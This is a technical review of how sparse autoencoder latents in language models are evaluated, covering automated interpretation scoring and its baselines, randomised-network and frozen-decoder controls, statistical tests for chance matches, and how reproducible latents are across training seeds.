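
Reconstruction scores describe a whole dictionary. To judge a single latent, researchers usually read the texts that activate it and look for something they have in common. People did this at first, but language models now do most of the reading.

### Rating latents by hand

Bricken and colleagues had one team member, Adam Jermyn, rate a random set of latents from the 4,096-latent dictionary alongside neurons from the same layer, without knowing which were which. He worked from examples at 11 activation levels, evenly spaced between zero and the maximum. The team thought its earlier work had relied too much on the strongest activations, where many neurons seem to respond to a single thing because their other responses appear only at lower levels.

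For each latent or neuron, Jermyn wrote an interpretation based on the examples and on the words it made the network more likely to predict next. He then gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the activating tokens fitted it (0–5)
- how well the predicted words fitted it (0–3)
- how specific it was (0–3)

Jermyn scored the interpretability of 412 activation levels separately, across 162 latents and neurons. The maximum score was 14, and the team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

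The gap is very large, even allowing for the only rater being on the team. But the analysis left out the 460 very rare or inactive latents, which make up 11% of the dictionary. Neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, since the reason for training an SAE was that neurons are hard to read. The comparison doesn't show whether a wide dictionary is better than a narrow one, or a strong encoder better than a weak one.

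### Handing the reading to a language model

Rating by hand is too slow for thousands of latents. Both Bricken's team and Cunningham and colleagues therefore adapted a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. Collect texts that activate the latent, and record its activation on each token.
2. Show them to a language model, which writes a short description of what activates the latent.
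3. In a new session, give a language model the description and some new texts, without the activations, and have it predict the latent's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations. The correlation between them is the latent's automated interpretation score.

In Bricken and colleagues' version, Claude wrote each description from 49 examples and made predictions on 60 new ones, each nine tokens long. Twenty of the new examples contained the tokens that most strongly activate the latent, but in other contexts. These would expose a description that was too broad, such as "the" for a latent that responds to "the" in physics. Claude's predictions were considerably better for latents than for neurons.

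Typical latents are less impressive than those usually shown in papers. Cunningham and colleagues list results for the first five latents in one dictionary, where the order is arbitrary. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. Another, which GPT-4 described as responding to actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so the description predicted its activations slightly worse than chance. In the early layers, the SAE's latents still scored higher on average than random directions and standard statistical decompositions, but this advantage almost disappeared by the last layer.

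The score depends heavily on the mix of test examples. Most latents fire so rarely that a random sample of text would contain almost no activations to predict, so researchers add examples that activate the latent. Suppose a description correctly identifies 95% of the tokens that activate a latent and wrongly picks out 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 97% of the time. In ordinary text, where the latent might fire on one token in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the tokens the description picks out would activate the latent. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their examples to match ordinary text, many latents' scores fell almost to zero.

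Scores also need a baseline. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) tests each description on 14 passages, ten chosen at random and four that activate the latent. If the latent is inactive on all the random passages, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time.

Some test sets can even give high scores to a rule that ignores the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing, a task in which a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such tests, cuts its activating passages so that the strongest activation nearly always falls on the middle token. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked on 500 random GPT-2 latents. Averaged over activating and non-activating examples, the rule's accuracy was 97.9%, compared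 with 83.8% for language models that had read the descriptions.

The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. With randomly placed marks on the non-activating examples, the rule's accuracy was 88.0%. The language models don't seem to have relied on the rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Even so, their 83.8% accuracy is weak evidence for the descriptions, because a rule that doesn't use them is more accurate.

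Swapping descriptions between latents gives a more informative baseline. Chen had a commercial model predict the activations of 49 latents on passages cut at random positions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when they were swapped. The descriptions clearly contained information about the latents, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in their activations.

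According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text and which examples were drawn affected scores more than the SAE's architecture did. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same scoring procedure.

Language model judges seem to agree with people. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty for SAEs, GPT-5-mini's answers matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, about 95% of the answers must have been of one kind, so two judges answering at random in those proportions would agree about 90% of the time.

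### Strong activations, weak activations and missed cases

A description can fit a latent's strongest activations and fail on its weak ones. In the case of the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which the latent was strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. That 25% is still far above the 0.13% of all tokens that are in Arabic script, so the weak activations carry some information. But anyone who treated every activation above zero as a sign of Arabic would get many false positives.

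Interference could produce this pattern. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the latent's encoder direction, that feature at strength 5 adds 1 to the latent's weighted sum, which may be enough to pass the threshold. Bricken and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the latent's direction is at a slight angle to the true feature. They also argue that weak activations matter less because they affect the output less.

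Researchers can check this by testing each activation level separately. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) wrote its descriptions from 40 examples, four from each tenth of the activation distribution, and then measured their accuracy across the same range. At low activations, descriptions were less accurate for SAE latents than for those of transcoders, which are similar networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no descriptions. Instead, a language model has to pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate the latent, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. This test also gives a separate result for each activation level.

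None of these checks shows a latent's sensitivity, meaning whether it fires whenever the concept is present. A reader who looks only at texts that activate a latent never sees the ones it missed. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired only on apostrophes but missed many. Other latents covered the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". Likewise, the Arabic latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", but a different latent did.

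In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a latent's sensitivity by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate the latent, and counting how many of the new texts also activated it. They used an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

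The failures to activate were not caused by flaws in the new texts. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, as we would expect if wider dictionaries have more absorption, as when the "dog" latent stays off for labradors. However, they could test only latents that fired often enough and still responded to shortened examples. This excluded 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs and 51% in SAEs with 65,000 latents. We don't know how including them would have affected the comparison.

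*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs for image models on pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. It found that adding latents could make an SAE's responses to these differences match the human-labelled concepts less well.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, separated the effect of width from that of the number of active latents. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured sensitivity by checking which of the latents active on a text remained active on a paraphrase. When they raised the width from 3,072 to 12,288 and the number of active latents allowed from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 65.0% to 58.5%. The sensitivity of common latents fell only from 99.8% to 95.6%, partly because a latent that is active on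 95% of all texts would remain active about 95% of the time even if the paraphrase were replaced with an unrelated text.

They then trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three limits on the number of active latents. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced the sensitivity of rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while changing the width made almost no difference. Over the same range, reconstruction error in the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so the SAEs fitted the activations better as their rare latents became less reliable.

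TopK's cutoff seems to be the cause. When more latents are allowed to be active, the scores just above and below the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a latent out of the active set. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, the last active place, fell to 155th after a paraphrase and switched off. When Huang and colleagues added a training penalty to keep active latents ranked above their competitors, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5% on a fresh set of texts, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same reconstruction error and still differ noticeably in sensitivity. The penalty did not help on Gemma-2-9B.

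These numbers come from an unusual setting. The team averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE. It counted latents as "rare" if they were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which would be frequent in most language model SAEs. Some latents may also represent a particular word or phrase, and those should switch off when a paraphrase removes it.

### Why good examples are easy to find

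A wide dictionary can be worse than a narrow one and still contain more good examples. If 10% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary are easy to read, but only 1% in a 131,072-latent dictionary, the narrow one has about 410 readable latents and the wide one about 1,310. An article that shows the best 20 from each would make them look equally good. The wide dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent that fits some concept by chance.

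Researchers can fix this by sampling latents at random. If 90 of 100 randomly drawn latents are readable, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 83% and 94%, however wide the dictionary is. Bricken and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their case studies, including the Arabic latent, because those latents were easier to analyse. They used Jermyn's ratings to try to assess the rest. When researchers filter latents before sampling, they should also report how many they removed, since a random sample of the remaining latents can't be used to estimate how many of the others are readable.

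Rating should be blind, with latents from both SAEs mixed together and unlabeled, because a rater who expects the new SAE to be better may try harder to find a pattern in its latents.

The researcher should also fix each description before seeing the test examples, because it is easy to stretch a description to fit examples already seen. GPT-4 described one latent in the list from Cunningham and colleagues as responding to the number 5, and weakly to personal names and some nouns. It wrote this before the test, so the score of 0.57 fairly measures how well the description predicts the latent's activity. If a rater had added the names and nouns after finding them among the test examples, the better fit would not be evidence that the description predicts better.

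### Are latents from stronger encoders readable?

O'Neill and colleagues used automated scoring to test whether stronger encoders find unnatural features. They compared a standard SAE, a multilayer encoder, and sparse coding with 100 search steps per batch. Each had 16,896 latents and was trained on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small over 406 million tokens.

The evaluation used 500 latents drawn at random from each autoencoder. GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent from its ten strongest activations and the output words that its direction made more likely. A second instance of GPT-4o then judged whether the description fit each of at least five activating and five non-activating examples. The score was F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of activating examples that the judge identifies.

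| Method | Median F1 | Reconstruction error (normalised) | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | about 0.6 | 0.061 | 36 | 11% |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.83 | 0.055 | 31 | 22% |
| Sparse coding | about 0.6 | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny values | none |

The multilayer encoder had a higher F1, a lower reconstruction error and a lower L0 than the standard SAE, but twice the share of dead latents, which never fire. Based on the results, O'Neill and colleagues reject the assumption that SAEs need simple encoders to remain interpretable.

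The dead latents probably don't explain the difference, even if they were the multilayer encoder's least readable ones. If the standard SAE lost its least readable latents until 22% were dead, its median would rise to the score now at about its 56th percentile. That score is unlikely to be as high as 0.83 unless scores rise very steeply just above the current median.

The scores are harder to interpret. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, a judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the median for the standard SAE. Broad descriptions can also score well. One latent from the multilayer encoder scored 0.899 with a description covering concrete nouns and actions that often appear in lists. The significance test either contains an error or used more data than the paper describes. Its reported statistic is 1,856, but the maximum possible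 with 1,500 scores is 1,499.

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they used only the strongest activations and that the multilayer encoder's advantage needs further investigation. They think sparse coding scored poorly because they had not optimised its training. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a multilayer encoder can produce readable latents, and weaker evidence that it produces more readable ones than a standard SAE. It provides little evidence about methods that search for each code.

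Reading the features also doesn't show whether the network itself can access what a strong encoder finds. It shows how a latent's activation relates to the input, at least on the kind of text tested. But the encoder computes that activation, and the network never receives it. For example, a multilayer encoder could separate French questions from all other text more cleanly than a linear one. Its latent would be easier to describe and would probably score higher, even if no later layer of the network treated French questions differently from other French sentences.

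## Comparisons with randomised controls

If a latent's readability comes from the text, an SAE should find similar latents in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by randomising the part whose learning they want to test and repeating the measurement. If the latents of a trained network score 0.90 on average and those of a random network score 0.88, both scores may be accurate, but only the difference of 0.02 is evidence that the trained network learned anything.

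### Control tasks for probes

Interpretability researchers had met the same problem with probes, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe may be accurate because the activations encode parts of speech, or because the probe has learned to recognise each word and memorised its usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict a word's tag only by memorising it. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

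On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more expressive probe, with a hidden layer, did about as well on real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Dropout, a common remedy for statistical overfitting, did not reliably increase selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on real tags.

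Controls can be flawed too, so we need to know exactly what the randomisation removed. Under random tags each word has exactly one tag, whereas a real word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this may make the control task trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe.

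### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- the model's own weights from before training began
- weights redrawn from a normal distribution, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix
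- the same redrawn weights, but with the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the trained weights, with a fresh random vector in place of each token's usual input vector every time the token occurs

The last version receives no usable information about the text, so its latents should be unreadable.

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. A Llama model described 100 random latents from each SAE and then did the fuzzing task with marked tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the version with noise inputs stayed near chance. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise version. More training data did not change the pattern in the two models where Heap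 and colleagues tried it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise found high automated scores for SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

Comparing a random network's loss before and after substitution means little, because the network predicts text very badly whether it receives the original activations or the reconstructions.

The trained and random networks did produce different kinds of latents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In random networks, they tended to fall on one token or a few. For example, one latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "papers", and one in a redrawn model fired on "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". In the trained networks, the activations became more spread out in later layers. The researchers saw accurately described latents that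 responded to many different tokens only in the trained networks.

The gap in scores was also wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in automated scores between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. SAE width could contribute to random networks doing better at larger sizes, since an SAE with enough latents can give most tokens their own latent. An SAE on the 70-million-parameter Pythia has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while one on the largest model has about five latents per token. But width is probably not the main reason, because the scores changed little when Heap and colleagues varied it from 12,288 to 98,304 latents on Pythia-160M.

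Chess is another exception. Heap and colleagues report that earlier work found SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its rare elements, such as the word "serendipitous", already correspond to concepts. A useful chess concept like a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

This is one of their two explanations for the main result: the text already has a sparse structure, and a random network preserves it. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is the code. If the layer multiplies this by any matrix $W$, the output is

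$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

$W$ changes the directions but not the code, so an SAE that recovers the code will have latents that fire on the same texts as before, even if $W$ is random. This argument is not exact for a transformer's nonlinear steps, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, a random network with a nonlinear layer preserved the sparse structure.

The other explanation is that random networks make data look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed both sparse data and pure Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the outputs. The sparse data was much easier to encode sparsely than the noise before going through the network, but only slightly easier afterwards. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

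The scoring procedure may contribute too. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reports that several interpretability researchers accept the results but attribute part of them to the automated pipeline. Some published descriptions are poor. For a latent that fired on the fragment "lat", the Llama model wrote "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". If a judge does well with a description like that, it must be using information other than the description.

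The latents found in random networks are still real. A latent for "papers" is readable because it responds to "papers", but its score is not evidence that the network learned anything about papers. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and their measure of token spread is evidence that SAEs do find more.

Other metrics give mixed results under this control. Shi and colleagues report that one *SAEBench* measure, how much worse a probe does after latents are removed, was higher for a random model than for a trained one. This comparison is hard to interpret because the benchmark scores each model relative to its own probe accuracy, and the random model's probes start out much worse. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) separated trained and random models more clearly by measuring how unevenly a dictionary's directions cover the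 activation space. On a random copy of the small model SmolLM2-135M, the measure stayed within 0.7% of its minimum. On the trained model, it was higher in all ten layers tested. This result covers only one pair of models, and because the measure describes the dictionary as a whole, it can't identify which latents reflect learning.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiments came up earlier, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used three controls:

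- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one turn during training, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The researchers trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. According to their abstract, the controls "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

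The interpretation and RAVEL scores come from the soft-frozen decoder control, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder control. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma with the BatchTopK architecture and 160 active latents.

| SAE | How far a dictionary direction can turn | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | no limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
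| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, directions fitted to the activations' spread | 0° | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random directions | no limit | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

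The frozen decoder does much worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction and RAVEL. With the JumpReLU architecture, its explained variance was 0.58, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. In single runs at 160 or more active latents, its RAVEL score was 0.57–0.62, against about 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE.

Even these scores make the frozen decoder look better than it is. The RAVEL score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions scored 0.06 above it. One version of the frozen encoder scored 0.40, which is worse than doing nothing. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every variant, including the trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. No edit there worked much better than leaving the model alone,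 so RAVEL can't separate good dictionaries from bad ones in those cases.

Explained variance also has a high baseline. By the same calculation as for the synthetic data, 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active at a time, can capture about 47% of the variance of pure noise. The frozen decoder's explained variance of 0.43 is therefore not evidence that its random directions resemble the model's features.

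The soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE, but its dictionary is far from random. A direction that has turned by 37 degrees is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training could set freely, so it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

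Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random feature has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent. That is correct for an exact match, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. Many latents are active together, and their learned parts can add up while their random parts largely cancel. For example, if 20 latents of strength 1 each turn 18 degrees towards the same feature, their learned parts sum to a length of 6.2 and their random parts to about 4.2.

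The stricter versions in the table support this reading. With a limit of 18 degrees, the learned part makes up at most a tenth of each direction's squared length. Yet going from the frozen SAE to this version raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and RAVEL from 0.56 to 0.68. Most of the soft-frozen SAE's improvement over the frozen one therefore seems to come from small learned adjustments.

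Korznikov and colleagues interpret the same result differently. In an ordinary SAE, they found that explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most dictionary directions were still close to their random initial values. They suggest that SAEs may improve mainly through tiny adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones. If so, a trained dictionary direction need not match a feature's direction, even when the SAE scores well. The experiment is good evidence for that conclusion, but not for the stronger one that random directions perform as well as learned ones.

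A control is also informative only if it randomises what the metric measures. Automated interpretation and sparse probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so interpretable latents in that control are not very surprising. The frozen-encoder control is more relevant. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, where guessing scores 0.5, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

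Over three training runs per variant, statistical tests favoured the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With so few runs, failing to detect a difference in the other comparisons doesn't establish that the scores are equal. The gaps are often small, and reporting only a trained SAE's probing accuracy of 0.72 would leave readers unaware that random directions reach 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls with any new SAE design and examining the gap on each metric separately. They describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs".

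Trained dictionaries do clearly better on some other tests. Shi and colleagues point to a study by Makelov and others that used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Trained dictionaries worked much better than a frozen decoder for controlling the model's answer through a few latents.

Two other papers used controls with no learned components. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a random encoder with the SAE's width and nearly the same average number of active latents did not reproduce the SAE's results on matching symbols. The control was imperfectly matched to the SAE, because 11% of the random latents never fired on the sample used to set their threshold. *SAE-Audit* (2026) found SAE latents more interpretable than random directions in a study of clinical-trial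 prediction. It also shows why a test needs mismatched descriptions. When the researchers scored each latent on passages written for a different latent's name, neurons and random directions still scored 36–66%, because they are active on almost any text, while the SAE's latents scored 2–4%.

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. used only SAEs with one-layer encoders. We don't yet know whether a more expressive encoder finds more structure specific to a trained network or just describes any activations better. Running a standard and a multilayer encoder on both trained and random networks would test this directly, much like the comparison that distinguished the linear probe from the probe with a hidden layer.

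### Chance matches between latents and labels

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good probing scores of their controls partly to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands some will match a concept by chance. A random direction may really be correlated with the concept, in which case it will also predict the concept on new texts. The match may also be luck in a small sample, which testing on new texts will reveal.

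To see how large a lucky match can be, suppose a researcher has 200 texts, each labelled positive or negative, and looks for the latent whose activation correlates most strongly with the label. The correlation of a latent with no real connection to the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. The largest of $m$ such correlations over $n$ texts is about

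$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} .$$

This is the earlier formula for fitting noise, with texts in place of dimensions. It gives a highest correlation of 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.34 for 131,072. (A more exact calculation gives averages of 0.28 and 0.31.) If the researcher had chosen a single latent in advance, a correlation of 0.31 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. But we should expect the best of 16,384 latents to correlate about this highly with the label even if none of them has anything to do with it.

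Using eight times as many latents raises the largest chance correlation by only 0.03. The number of texts matters more. With 131,072 latents, it takes about 2,400 texts to bring that correlation down to 0.1. Real latents also overlap and often fire rarely, which lowers the risk of a high correlation by chance. For example, a latent that fires equally strongly on just two of 200 balanced texts can't have a correlation above 0.10.

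The simplest protection is a fresh test set. The researcher picks the best latent on the first 200 texts and then measures its correlation on 200 new ones. Because the second test involves only one latent, an unrelated latent's correlation will exceed 0.14 in either direction only about one time in 20, however many latents the search covered. The new correlation is also a fairer estimate of the latent's strength, since luck usually inflates the top score in a search. If the researcher tests 20 latents on the new texts, the second test needs a correction for 20 comparisons.

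A permutation test works without new texts. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search, and records the best correlation. After 1,000 shuffles, the recorded values show how strong a correlation the search finds by chance. If the original best correlation is higher than 95% of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so the test allows for latents that overlap or rarely fire. Each repeat must search every latent, because testing only the original winner would ignore how it was selected. If several texts come from the same document, their labels should move together.

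Researchers often want a list of related latents instead of a single winner. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries in such a list. The method gives each latent an artificial twin. The twins have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels. A model then predicts the labels from the latents and their twins together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight the model gives latent $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight it gives the twin, the latent's score is

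$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| .$$

A latent unrelated to the label is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. To keep false discoveries to an expected 10%, the method selects latents above the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1 .$$

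Enkhbayar tried this on an SAE with 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations requires more texts than latents, so he kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or below.

He concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but doesn't count missed ones. A latent that carries information about sentiment can still fail the test if the evidence is too weak or if the model gives the weight to a similar latent. His own results suggest that he missed some. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. Unrelated latents should score negative about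 as often as positive, so they should account for at most about 180 of the positive scores. That leaves at least about 150 latents, or roughly 30%, with some connection to sentiment. He also treats the most negative scores as signs of misleading latents, but unrelated latents should produce negative scores about half the time.

The 10% limit is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false. The limit also holds only if the twins are statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Enkhbayar generated the twins from a normal distribution, but SAE latents can't be negative and are often exactly zero. A simple check would be to shuffle the labels and count how many latents still pass. His selection also left out 98% of the dictionary, including most of the rare latents. He measured the model's 77.4% accuracy only on the sentences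 he had used to fit it.

Fresh texts, permutations and knockoffs can all show that a latent is related to a label, but they don't test whether the network learned the relation or uses it. A random network could easily have a latent for the word "wonderful", which would predict positive reviews in new texts and could pass all three tests.

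## Retraining with other seeds, data and widths

The controls in the last section test the latents of one trained SAE against chance. Researchers can also retrain the SAE with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. If a latent corresponds to something in the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn a similar latent. Researchers also vary the training data and the width.

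### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,481 in another. Researchers have to pair the latents before comparing them, usually by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions. As in the synthetic tests, they can match each latent to its nearest neighbour or use the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds.

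The two rules can give different results. Suppose two latents in the first SAE have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent A in the second SAE, and 0.2 and 0.3 with latent B. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the nearest-neighbour rule pairs both latents with A, and both count as found again. The one-to-one rule pairs the first with A and the second with B, because 0.9 + 0.3 is more than 0.2 + 0.8, so only the first counts as found again.

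The choice between these rules has made little difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the sets of matched latents under the two rules overlapped by about 98%. The threshold matters much more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two SAEs for the language model Qwen3-8B and required both the encoder and the decoder directions to match. The SAEs shared 73% of their latents at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

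Most studies use a cosine threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance matches in high dimensions fall far below this threshold. With 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest one to a given latent has a cosine of about 0.15. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two trained dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match at 0.7.

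They also checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. For latents that reappeared in every run, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

### The same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seeds differed. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

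By this rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%. The language models differ too, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of width. But when Paulo and Belrose varied the width on Pythia-160M, wider SAEs again shared a smaller fraction of their latents. Increasing the number of active latents also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

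Some latents are much more reproducible than others. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight.

Latents found in only one SAE were less interpretable on average, but some had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had an accuracy of 0.865 on a balanced test, though its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something else.

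SAE design also affects the result. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often each latent of a GPT-2 SAE reappeared in other runs, using only decoder directions and a threshold of 0.7. The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each. The table gives results for several designs at that width.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
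|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

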